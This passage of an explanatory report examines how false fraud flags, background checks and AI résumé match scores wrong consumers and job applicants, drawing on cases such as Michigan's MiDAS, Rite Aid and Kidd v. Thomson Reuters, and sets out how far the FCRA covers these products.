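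The American figures are even less informative. In a letter (United States Senate, 2025), Senators Andy Kim and Elizabeth Warren asked ChexSystems how many disputes it received, how many succeeded and whether it had ever studied its error rate. No answer seems to be public. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 104,200 complaints about checking and savings accounts in 2025, but these include unrelated problems such as overdraft fees and rude staff. When customers complained that they couldn't access their deposits, companies gave suspected fraud as one of the reasons.

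### Why most flags can be wrong

Because fraud is rare, most of the transactions that even a good detector flags can be legitimate. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 transactions, or 0.1 percent, are fraudulent. This is a realistic rate for some payments. Zelle, a US payment network that Early Warning Services runs, reported that more than 99.9 percent of its payments in the first half of 2022 had no report of fraud or scams.

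If the system catches 90 percent of the fraud, it correctly flags 900 transactions. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,000 honest transactions, it adds 9,990 false positives. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or 8.3 percent, are correct. Statisticians call this share the system's precision.

Suppose that 20 percent of honest customers carry a wrong attribute, such as an old address, that raises their false positive rate to 4 percent. If they make 20 percent of the honest transactions, they get 7,992 false flags. The other 80 percent, still at 1 percent, also get 7,992. Precision falls to 900 in 16,884, or 5.3 percent, and a fifth of honest customers receive half of all false flags. Someone who makes 50 payments a year would expect one false flag every two years with correct data, but two a year with the wrong attribute.

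The bank could easily miss this because it still catches 90 percent of the fraud, and its overall false positive rate rises only from 1 to 1.6 percent. To find the problem, it would have to check whether it keeps wrongly flagging the same customers.

The table adds two variations. One has a higher threshold, and I assume the system then catches 70 percent of fraud and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of honest transactions.

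The other applies the original system to current account applications. Banks identify about one in 100 of these as fraudulent, according to an Experian figure that Lipson quotes.

| Per 1,000,000 cases | Fraud caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 900 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| A fifth of honest customers carry a wrong attribute | 900 of 1,000 | 15,984 | 5.3% |
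| Higher threshold | 700 of 1,000 | 1,998 | 25.9% |
| Account applications, 1% fraudulent | 9,000 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

The higher threshold misses 200 more frauds but flags 7,992 fewer honest transactions. If the average fraud costs the bank £500, avoiding each false flag costs it about £12.50. A short hold on a grocery payment probably does the customer less harm than that, while a frozen house deposit does far more. But the bank bears much of the loss from missed fraud and little of the harm from false flags, so it has a reason to set the threshold too low.

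A flag with low precision can still be useful. In the original example, a flagged transaction is about 80 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one. That is a good reason to ask the customer about it, but not enough to justify closing the account without asking.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated fraud flags as findings of fraud. In October 2013 its new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began deciding whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS used government and employer records, not commercial profiles.

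Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the software's conclusions and that the system had automatically imposed large fines and penalties. *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, published by InsuranceNewsNet, reports that by the state's own account, 93 percent of the findings that no human reviewed were wrong. That figure covers only the unreviewed findings, though people often apply it to the whole system. Of about 50,000 fraud findings made up to August 2015, the state had by then confirmed that more than 20,000 were false, and it was still reviewing others. MiDAS also examined claims from the previous six years, so some people had to account for benefits they had received as early as 2007.

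Redress for the Michigan claimants was slow and uneven. They sued in 2015, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the class at about 3,000 people, who were to get back more than the state had wrongly taken. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. Under an earlier settlement, more than 35,000 people were expected to qualify for reversals and in many cases refunds. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that the contractors behind the software settled separately with four claimants for $180,000.

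A bank's fraud system can fail in the same way, even with better data than a broker sells. Two records may disagree for an innocent reason that the software can't take into account unless someone asks. Only about 7 percent of MiDAS's unreviewed findings were correct, close to the 8.3 percent in the example above, and the penalties followed automatically.

The comparison has limits. Claimants could accuse the state of taking their property without due process, a constitutional claim that a private bank's customers generally don't have. Banks also have a reason to check for mistakes that the agency didn't have, because they lose business when they drive away honest customers. That reason is weak when the customers bring in little money.

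### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Its staff built a database of people they believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores, and the system alerted employees when a face on camera seemed to match someone in the database. As with a Cifas marker, a suspicion recorded in one place could affect how the person was treated in another.

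The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid's system operated in hundreds of stores and that employees had wrongly accused customers, particularly women and people of colour. Progressive Grocer reports that the database held tens of thousands of images, many of them poor ones from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, and that the system produced thousands of false matches. The error rate is unknown, largely because Rite Aid didn't track it. The FTC also faulted the company for not testing accuracy after deployment and for training staff badly. Employees were supposed to report bad matches, but Rite Aid didn't make sure they did.

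EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* reports that Rite Aid used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where the largest group was not white. Even with equal error rates, people there would have faced more false alerts. According to Retail Dive, the company disputed some of the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores.

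The 2023 order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Before using such a system later, the company must set up a monitoring programme to address the risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* says the order's safeguards also apply to other automated systems that use biometric information to track or flag shoppers. They include telling people when the company adds them to a system's database and when it acts against them because of a match, and answering their complaints in writing. A bank that files a Cifas marker has no comparable duty to tell the customer.

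### The case for secrecy

Companies rarely explain a fraud flag in detail, because the details can help fraudsters. A thief who learns that a new phone triggered the block will try to make the next phone look familiar. Cifas reports that criminals who take over accounts already disable alerts and change details gradually to avoid detection. Which? criticises the banks but accepts that closing accounts quickly and without giving a reason can be an important tool against fraud. Lawmakers have partly accepted this argument, and several laws make exceptions for fraud prevention.

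The argument works well for model weights and thresholds, which would help criminals with every later attempt, but less well for facts about the customer. If the bank tells the woman who moved that it has her old address, she can correct it, and a criminal elsewhere learns almost nothing. The bank needs to confirm her identity first, or it might tell an impostor which stolen detail to fix.

Keeping a marker itself secret is harder to defend, because Cifas will show people their own entries if they ask and prove who they are. An experienced money mule can easily check, so the rule mainly keeps the information from people who have never heard of Cifas.

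Some evidence needs protection, but a company can still show it to an independent reviewer. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* asks firms for other banks' fraud reports, recordings of their calls with the customer, six months of earlier statements and records of how the disputed payments were authenticated. Firms must also explain why they think the customer took part in the fraud and wasn't an innocent party. The ombudsman can then test the accusation without publishing the bank's methods. But this helps only people who know they can complain, and the ombudsman can't consider complaints against the fraud databases themselves.

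Setfords' *Petition to require banks to give a specific, contestable reason* (2023), from a law firm that represents people with fraud markers, calls for detailed explanations of account closures, an appeal system and published standards of proof for every fraud database. Uber drivers who lost their accounts over alleged fraud have also gone to court for explanations. UK rules now entitle holders of most accounts opened since 28 April 2026 to 90 days' notice of closure and a specific reason, according to Banxta's *Account frozen or closed*, a guide from a company that helps businesses find accounts. The right doesn't apply when the provider suspects serious crime, so it may not help people wrongly flagged for fraud.

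### The case for speed

Speed matters because Zelle payments generally arrive within minutes, and a bank that waits for a full investigation may find the account empty. In research cited by American Banker's *Early Warning Services adds identity security unit Certos*, 41 percent of bankers named real-time payment fraud as their top concern for 2026. Reviewing all 10,890 flags in the example by hand would also be expensive, taking about 1,800 hours at ten minutes each.

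Most flags don't need a full review. The bank can hold the payment and message the customer to ask whether they made it. This won't catch every fraud, because a scam victim may confirm the payment and a money mule may lie. It would still clear many honest customers within minutes and leave staff more time for the other cases.

A bank may have to stop a payment within seconds, but it rarely needs to close an account or file a six-year marker that fast, so it can hear from the customer first. Closures don't stop organised groups for long, because the groups can recruit new mules. UK firms are shutting hundreds of thousands of suspected mule accounts, according to Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026), yet the groups are still moving money. An honest customer with a marker, however, may struggle to open any account.

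## How job screens use profile data and where they fail

Employers often screen an applicant twice. First, software gives the application a match score for the job, which recruiters use to choose which applications to read. Later, sometimes after making an offer, the employer orders a background check, in which a screening company searches court, employment and identity records for the applicant's name. The match score is a prediction, while the background report contains factual claims that can be true or false, such as that someone has a conviction. An applicant with a low match score may never learn why the employer didn't reply.

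### From a name to a background report

The employer gives the screening company the applicant's name, birth date and other identifiers, and says what to search for. This can include criminal, credit and driving records, past jobs, salary, education and professional licences, according to CFPB guidance. Much of the work is automated. According to the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, companies often generate reports by matching a name and birth date against large databases of criminal records. Three of the largest screening companies, First Advantage, Sterling and HireRight, produce more than 50 million checks a year, and Checkr produces another 12 million.

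Errors can enter before a background search begins. American courts keep records inconsistently, which makes complete records hard to get, according to Reg Report's *Challenges to criminal background screening outlined in bureau report* (2019). A database copy also goes out of date when a court seals the original. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told a federal appeals court that as many as 46 states allow some form of sealing.

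The search can then attach a stranger's record, as in the Maria Lopez example, or the company may describe the right record wrongly. *Comments to the CFPB on data brokers*, by the research and advocacy group Upturn, gives the example of a misdemeanour that appears as a felony. It adds that background checks now commonly include a conclusion about the risk of accepting the applicant. An employer that reads only this conclusion cannot notice a wrong address or middle name in the record behind it.

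Some mismatches are easy to spot. HR Dive, a trade news site, describes a lawsuit in which a job candidate says Sterling sent the employer Great Wolf a record belonging to someone of a different race, with a different address and no middle name, though the candidate has one. Sterling's parent company declined to comment. The FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a "consumer reporting agency"?* treats a different middle name or birth date as a sign that a company's procedures may not be reasonable.

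Employment history checks can fail even when no records are mismatched. Moneywise reports that a woman named Tucker could not start a $165-an-hour job as planned in late 2025 after HireRight flagged "potential conflicts" in her history of contract and freelance work. She calls it a small problem. Freelancers may have no personnel department to confirm when they worked, so a check designed for ordinary employees can make an honest history look suspicious.

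The best evidence on criminal records comes from Lageson and Stewart's *The problem with criminal records* (2024). They compared official state reports for 101 people with two private checks on each person, one from a company regulated by federal law and one from an unregulated source such as a people-search website. For 60 percent of participants, the regulated check listed at least one charge the person did not have, compared with 50 percent for the unregulated check. About 90 percent had at least one real charge that a check missed. Stewart, quoted in HR Dive, attributed the errors partly to matching records by name and birth date instead of by unique identifiers such as fingerprints.

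These figures don't give the error rate for job applicants in general. A check can miss a charge only if the person has one, so at least nine in ten participants had a record, and people with a record are exposed to more kinds of error. The sample also came only from New Jersey, and with 101 people, the 60 percent figure could be off by about ten points either way. Even so, the regulated checks did no better than the unregulated ones at leaving out false charges.

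The industry's trade association, PBSA (2024), replies that its members' reports are more complete than a search of the FBI's fingerprint database, and that employers generally get them within 48 hours. If so, employers face a trade-off, because fingerprints identify the person better but the FBI's database has fewer of the records.

### From a résumé to a match score

Eightfold, the vendor in the Kistler lawsuit, has described its scoring in unusual detail. A parser first separates the résumé into fields for skills, jobs and education. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the company's system in which a data scientist's résumé becomes a list of 24 skills, with "ML" and "Machine Learning" as separate entries.

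The software can draw on more than the résumé. Eightfold (2025) says it can also use the employer's databases and career information from LinkedIn, if the employer has connected it. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges a wider search that includes blogs and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. So an error can come from a page the applicant never submitted.

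Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching*, written by one of its engineers, describes the next steps. The software represents each skill, job title and employer as a vector, a list of numbers like a position on a map. Related items lie close together, so "Google" is near "Microsoft" and far from "KFC". To compare an applicant with a job, the software takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It does this once for all the applicant's skills and once for recent skills only, and makes similar comparisons for titles and employers.

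The software also predicts the applicant's next job. A neural network trained on hundreds of millions of careers estimates the title and kind of company that would normally come next, and the software compares both with the vacancy. Eightfold calls the company part "hireability". In its example, an engineer who has moved from Shopify to Stripe will probably go to a company like Google and not to Starbucks. This could help a recruiter decide whom to approach, but it seems much less useful for assessing someone who has already applied to Starbucks, since the application is better evidence of what that person wants.

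A final model combines hundreds of such features. Eightfold trained it on tens of millions of past pairs of candidates and jobs, using records of who advanced, who was hired and who did well. The software scales the result to a score from 0 to 5, rounded to the nearest half point. According to the engineer, people with high scores are "likely to engage and succeed at securing the job". The score is partly a prediction of what employers will do, so a good candidate whom past employers would have undervalued can get a low score that is accurate as a prediction.

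Eightfold says its score doesn't replace human judgement. It says recruiters can open applications in any order and see how skills, past work and titles contributed to the score. SAP's *Introducing Winston Match*, on a rival product, warns that relying only on a score to decide can be problematic. Whether recruiters follow this advice depends largely on how many applications they have.

### How one wrong entry costs an applicant the job

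Oracle's match score compares a company's existing workers with other jobs there. In Oracle's example, a job requires artificial intelligence and data science. A worker who has the first skill gets 1 for it. The worker has analytical thinking instead of data science, and the software rates the two as 0.3 similar, so the score is the average, (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65.

If the profile leaves out artificial intelligence by mistake, and the closest remaining skill also rates 0.3, the score falls to 0.30. If the software wrongly credits a rival with data science, the rival's score rises from 0.65 to 1. A worker with an accurate profile can therefore lose out to a rival because of an error in the rival's profile.

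A wrongly inferred skill can also hurt the person it describes. Suppose an accountant's three skills match a job exactly, for a cosine of 1. The résumé mentions clients in the software business, so the parser adds three programming skills that are unrelated to accounting. If the system simply adds up the skill vectors, the total points halfway between the two fields and the cosine drops to 0.71, even though the accountant still has all three matching skills.

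A missing job does more damage because it removes the skills used there, may make the remaining ones look old, and changes the career history that Eightfold's software uses to predict the next title and employer. One parsing fault therefore distorts several features at once, so having hundreds of features is less of a safeguard than it appears.

Some systems also have hard cutoffs. In a new grading option from Workday, an applicant who meets every basic qualification gets an A or B, and anyone else gets a C or D. If the parser drops an employer and leaves an applicant short of a required five years' experience, the applicant can't get above a C. Workday shows recruiters which requirement the applicant failed and the relevant part of the parsed profile. Its separate skills comparison lists "Skills Not Found". A recruiter could easily spot the mistake in either place, but only after opening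 the application of someone with a poor grade.

Many recruiters won't read far down a ranked list of applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied jobs that drew 2,404 applications on average. A scale from 0 to 5 in half points has 11 possible values, so if scores were evenly spread, about 219 people would share each one. A recruiter who stopped after 200 applications would read only people with a 5 and would miss an applicant whom a parsing error had moved to 4.5. Low ranks matter less when fewer people apply. The paper cites earlier work in which employers with fewer applications shortlisted between 18 and 31 percent of people in the bottom half.

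### Tests of automated screening

Anzenberg and colleagues, who all work for Eightfold, tested its score on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. The score ranks a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best general-purpose language models. But the paper counts a candidate as successful if the employer invited them to an on-site interview, made an offer or hired them. The test therefore measures agreement with employers, and if recruiters saw the score before they chose, some of that agreement comes from the score's influence on their choices. Eightfold's *Retaining and growing talent through skills-based hiring* also compares promotion and retention among employees hired with different scores, but data on people who got the job can't show how many good applicants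 a low score kept out.

Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing résumés so that they know which is better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 186 real job descriptions. Language models wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. Nine language models were then asked to choose the better of two résumés or decline to choose. The table shows the share of correct choices for five of them, averaged over résumés written by two models.

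| Model | One qualification differs | Two differ | Three differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69.5% | 88.5% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 82% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 71.5% | 82% |

In most of the failures, the model declined to choose, and a person could then decide. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the weaker résumé in about 0.3 percent of all pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, did so in about 18 percent. Accuracy fell by nine points on average when the researchers used real résumés from an online forum, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would very likely do better, but an employer might still run an old, cheap model, and an applicant has no way to find out which model was used.

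A screen should also produce the same result when only the presentation of a profile changes. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote profiles of 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and presented each in five ways, including as polished prose and with the jumbled text that software produces when it extracts a badly laid-out file. Six small open models scored each version separately. Depending on the model, changing the presentation altered the outcome of 28.5 to 45.6 percent of comparisons between two candidates. For Qwen2.5-7B, jumbled text had the largest effect, altering 47.2 percent of comparisons.

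Not every change was a mistake. The six candidates for each occupation formed 15 possible pairs. Three of those pairs were between equals, where a tie could become a narrow preference without much consequence. These pairs are a fifth of the total, so even if the result changed for all of them, it also changed for unequal candidates in at least 8.5 percent of all comparisons. The models were also very small by current standards. Still, the result on jumbled text matters for real applicants, because a parser normally processes the file before any model does.

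*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested larger and newer open models. The researchers created 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, again by removing or adding qualifications, and ran each model 20 times on every résumé. When they removed three required qualifications and asked about each requirement separately, the detection rate ranged from 26 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Failing to detect a missing qualification favours applicants who lack it at the expense of those who have it.

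All four models were also affected by order, choosing the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. An employer can reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders, at twice the cost.

The models also used the 100-point scale differently. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the score that best separated the résumés it would shortlist from those it would reject. These cut-offs were between 53 and 73. An employer that used a cut-off of 65 for every model would reject people whom MiniMax-M3 itself would shortlist and accept some whom DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reject. A vendor that replaces its model without resetting the cut-off could start rejecting suitable people even if their profiles haven't changed.

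### When one score reaches many employers

If ten employers each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified person, the chance that all ten reject that person is about one in ten million (0.2 to the tenth power). If all ten rely on the same faulty score, the chance is one in five. If two independent vendors each serve five of the employers, the chance is one in 25.

The average number of wrong rejections is two out of ten in every case, but sharing a vendor concentrates them on fewer people. Someone whom two employers wrongly reject can still work for one of the other eight, while someone whom all ten reject can't work for any of them.

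*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) set out this concern for hiring, and Bommasani and colleagues later tested it on real decisions. Their data came from pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. The software compares the results with those of an employer's current staff to decide whether to recommend the applicant. It reuses stored results if the person applies for another job screened by pymetrics within 330 days, so one unlucky session can affect later applications.

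The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software did not recommend 41.8 percent of them. If decisions were independent at that average rate, about 3 percent of people who applied for four jobs would get no recommendations, as would about 0.02 percent of those who applied for ten. The actual figures were 10 percent and 4 percent. A calculation in the paper that allows for differences between jobs also showed more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

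Bommasani and colleagues then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited applicants to jobs similar to those they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every job below 0.1 percent, compared with the ten they would have needed if the decisions had been independent.

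These rejections weren't necessarily wrong. Some people may suit few of the jobs they apply for, and separate employers who judged them accurately would also reject them repeatedly. The researchers compared their results with an older experiment in which 108 large companies received 83,000 fictional applications and repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance. But the experiment's designers had made the fictional applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in quality, which would produce some repeated rejection even without a shared vendor.

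Using different vendors may help less than it would if their models' errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 employers that each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent choices would have left out only 0.3 percent. Some of these résumés were poor fits, but the models' departures from human ratings were also correlated, and more so among the more accurate models. As screening models improve, their remaining errors may fall on the same people even when employers buy from competing companies.

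*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. Employers who agree on a ranking can't all hire the person at the top, so they move down the list until they fill their vacancies. About as many people are left without jobs as when employers rank applicants differently, although they may be different people. In simulations, Kim and colleagues found that successful applicants tended to get jobs they liked better under a shared model, because several employers wanted them and they could choose.

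The objection is persuasive about total employment, but it doesn't address the harm to an applicant ranked last because a parser dropped one of their jobs. If employers ranked applicants separately, that applicant would probably find one that had read the résumé correctly, and someone else would miss out for another reason. When employers share a faulty score, the same person misses out every time until somebody corrects the profile.

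### The case for screening at volume

Reading 2,404 applications for one vacancy at two minutes each takes 80 hours, or two working weeks. By Anzenberg and colleagues' estimates, a language model could score all of them for between $2 and $50. Without software, a busy recruiter would probably read the first few hundred, or search for keywords and miss people who describe the same skill differently. Eightfold makes this argument for its own product, and the argument is a good one. Hurried recruiters also make mistakes. None of these experiments had recruiters judge the same résumés under time pressure, so the results can't show that software does worse than they would.

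The volume of applications justifies ranking them, but not ignoring everyone at the bottom. At pymetrics' average rejection rate, about 1,000 of those 2,404 people would fail the screen. A recruiter could read a random 50 of their applications in under two hours, with the scores hidden because people tend to follow them. If five of the 50 applicants were well qualified, the employer could expect about 100 well-qualified people among those rejected, and would know that something was wrong with the screen.

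High volume is a weaker argument against human review of background checks, since an employer usually orders them only for the few people it wants to hire. Volume is more of a problem for the screening companies, and the four named above produce some 62 million reports a year. But having a person review each report for one minute would take about 520 full-time workers across the four companies, and only reports with damaging entries would need review.

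## Which profiles and decisions the law covers

The same false conviction can reach an employer through a background report, a research platform sold for fraud prevention, or a low match score. US federal law lets the applicant see and dispute the background report. It may give no such right over the research platform, and courts haven't yet decided whether it gives one over match scores. People whose profiles fall outside a law's definitions get none of its rights, however wrong the profiles are.

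### The FCRA's two definitions

Most FCRA duties arise only when a consumer reporting agency supplies a consumer report. The statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, defines an agency as a person or company that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for money or as a non-profit cooperative, to supply consumer reports to third parties. The agency must also use interstate commerce, which is rarely in doubt. Companies mostly dispute whether they assemble or evaluate consumer information and whether their purpose is to supply consumer reports.

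A consumer report is a communication from such an agency that meets two further conditions. First, it must bear on the person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. Second, someone must use it, expect to use it or have collected it, at least partly, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for personal credit or insurance, for a job, or for another purpose that the Act authorises. Those other purposes include transactions that the consumer starts and reviews of existing accounts, so a report that leads a bank to refuse or close an account can qualify.

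The law's definitions of "agency" and "consumer report" are circular. An agency is a company that intends to supply consumer reports, and a report counts as a consumer report only if an agency supplies it. Courts have mostly resolved this by asking what the seller intended.

The law excludes several kinds of communication from its definition of a consumer report. A company may pass on information about its own dealings with a customer, so a bank that tells another company about its customer's bounced cheques has not made a consumer report. ChexSystems can't use this exclusion, because its entries describe what happened between customers and their banks. Companies under common ownership may also share information about their own dealings with customers among themselves. A card issuer's approval of a particular purchase on credit is also excluded.

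The table applies the main elements to three products. It assumes that an outside company supplies each one, because a score that a bank computes from its own records and does not share is not a communication to anyone.

| Element | Marketing profile | Fraud score | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembles or evaluates information | Yes | Yes, if the supplier combines or scores data | Disputed, because vendors say they only supply software |
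| Bears on one of the seven characteristics | Almost always | Usually, though a bare identity check may not | Yes |
| Purpose | Advertising, unless the seller intends or tolerates other uses | Eligibility for an account, or only fraud prevention, depending on the product | Employment |
| Exclusion the seller might claim | Rarely any | Its own dealings with the customer | Its own dealings with the applicant |
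| Likely result | Outside | Inside or outside, depending on how the supplier sells it | Undecided |

A marketing label for likely income falls outside the FCRA because the broker sells it for advertising, not because of its accuracy or its content, which plainly bears on credit capacity. A broker that knowingly sells the same label to a lender for judging applicants has supplied a consumer report, which is why the FTC sent warning letters to the ten brokers that seemed willing to make such sales.

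### What the seller intended

In November 2014 Lindsey Kidd was the top candidate for a job with Georgia's public health department. The department looked her up on CLEAR, a research platform that Thomson Reuters sells mainly to government agencies and police, and found a false record of a theft conviction. She couldn't get the record corrected in time and lost the job.

The department read something much like an ordinary background report. It described Kidd, it came from a company that compiles records for money, and an employer relied on it to reject her. But in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency. The judges read the law's phrase "for the purpose of" as requiring a specific intent to supply consumer reports. Kidd had argued that it was enough for a company to intentionally sell a report that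 turned out to meet the definition of a consumer report.

Thomson Reuters had strong evidence about its intent. It asked customers why they wanted access, made them promise not to use CLEAR for hiring or credit, had them confirm a permitted reason before each search, and investigated reports of misuse. Of 144 million searches between 2012 and 2016, only 46 led to an allegation of use for an FCRA purpose. The company found no misuse in 12 of these, made the users in 24 others renew their promise, and closed the accounts involved in the remaining ten.

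The figure of 46 is a minimum, because rejected applicants seldom learn which database an employer consulted. Even if the true number were a thousand times higher, it would represent only about one search in 3,100. The court was probably right that Thomson Reuters did not mean to sell hiring reports.

Kidd warned that companies could escape the FCRA by adding a disclaimer to their contracts. The judges replied that a disclaimer alone would not be enough and that courts must look at everything the company did. If a company knew that many customers used its data for covered decisions and did too little to stop them, a jury could infer the intent. A broker that sells to anyone with a credit card is therefore in a weaker position than Thomson Reuters was.

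The ruling gives data sellers a good reason to vet their customers, but it does little for a person in Kidd's position. The employer's duty to show an applicant the report before rejecting them also applies only to consumer reports. If CLEAR's output isn't one, Kidd probably had no FCRA claim against the department either, even though it had used the platform for a purpose the seller forbade.

### When fraud data fall inside the FCRA

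Thomson Reuters marketed CLEAR for law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity verification, and the judges in *Kidd* described these purposes as outside the FCRA. They didn't have to consider a fraud check that itself leads to a refusal, because Georgia's department had run a background check.

Suppliers of fraud data have taken different positions on whether the FCRA covers them. ChexSystems accepts that it is a consumer reporting agency, and the FCRA has a category for nationwide agencies that keep files on people's cheque-writing history. Banks use its reports to help decide who is eligible to open an account. A supplier of identity scores can say that its product is for checking whether applicants are who they claim to be, not whether they are eligible.

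The distinction between verifying identity and judging eligibility has some merit. A bank has to know whom it is dealing with before it can judge that person's eligibility, and an impostor is not the consumer whom the FCRA protects. The distinction works less well when the check mistakes a real customer for an impostor. If the bank refuses that customer because a supplier lists an old address, the supplier's data determine whether the customer gets an account, just as a false entry at ChexSystems would.

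In the earlier example, a woman who had moved house paid a builder from a new phone. The FCRA doesn't cover the bank's own observations about her phone and the new payee, because they never left the bank. The outdated address came from outside the bank and pushed her score over the threshold. Whether the FCRA covers the address depends on who supplied it and for what purpose, and she can't easily find out either.

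### Match scores before *Kistler*

Tracee Sweet applied for a hospitality job through LinkedIn and heard that she had gotten it. The company then withdrew the offer after checking references she hadn't given. She suspected it had found them with LinkedIn's Reference Search, which listed people who might have worked with a candidate. She and three others sued LinkedIn under the FCRA. In *Sweet v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2015), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim on four grounds.

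Two of the grounds concerned data that people had supplied themselves. LinkedIn's members gave it their work histories to publish, so the judge treated these histories as part of LinkedIn's own dealings with its members, which the FCRA excludes. He also found that LinkedIn was not acting as a consumer reporting agency, because it was carrying out its members' wish to share the information.

The other grounds concerned the list of possible references, which described other people and so did not bear on the candidate's character or mode of living. LinkedIn also marketed the list as a way to find people who could talk about a candidate. The judge compared it to a telephone directory for the candidate's workplace. An employer could use such a directory to find former colleagues without turning it into a consumer report.

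A match score differs from the list of references on both of these points, because it describes the applicant and vendors sell it for assessing applicants. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says that Eightfold's product labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert", which are personal characteristics as the term is ordinarily read. The grounds about self-supplied data are more useful to vendors, since most of what they process comes from the applicant's résumé. However, LinkedIn's members wanted other people to read their work histories, while applicants don't submit résumés in the hope that a vendor will give employers a low score.

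A later case concerned software used to evaluate loan applications. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, let them use its program Desktop Underwriter to check whether it would buy a loan. Richard and Kristin Zabriskie had sold a home for less than they owed on it, and they waited the two years that Fannie Mae required before refinancing another. Three of the program's eight reports on them listed a foreclosure instead of that sale, which would have meant waiting seven years. The program listed the foreclosure because of a payment code in a credit bureau's data.

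A jury awarded the couple $30,000, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment by two votes to one in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). The majority held that Fannie Mae did not intend to supply reports on borrowers, because its purpose was to tell lenders which loans it would buy. The dissenting judge thought that Fannie Mae had taken on the responsibilities of a consumer reporting agency once it reported a foreclosure as well as saying whether it would buy the loan.

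The court's first version of the opinion, which Justia's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) summarises, also held that Fannie Mae did not assemble or evaluate consumer information. The judges amended the opinion in October 2019 and left that question open. The first version would have helped a hiring software vendor argue that its customers do the evaluating. The amended ruling is less useful to a vendor like Eightfold, because Fannie Mae had its own reason for judging the loans, whereas a vendor of match scores assesses applicants only to tell the employer about them.

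### A circular and a rule that did not last

The CFPB, which shares enforcement of the FCRA with the FTC, tried to settle some of these questions in late 2024. Its Circular 2024-06 stated that background dossiers and algorithmic scores generally count as consumer reports when outside companies assemble or evaluate the information and employers use it to make decisions about workers. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026), a survey by lawyers in the field, describes the circular as focusing on how employers use the information rather than how a vendor generates it.

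FTC staff had long advised that a company selling software for compiling reports was not a consumer reporting agency, since it assembled nothing itself. The CFPB disagreed in a footnote to the circular. It said a software provider could be an agency if it assembled or evaluated consumer data to develop the software, or if the software did so when producing reports on workers. Under that reading, a provider could qualify by training a model on data about other people's careers.

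In December 2024 the CFPB went further and proposed a rule on data brokers. Kuehn and colleagues describe four changes to the definition of a consumer report:

- Information about a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income tier would count whatever the seller's purpose.
- Any information would count if the buyer used it for a purpose the FCRA covers, even if the seller neither intended nor expected that.
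- Data without names could count if somebody could link them back to a person. The proposal offered several versions of this test.
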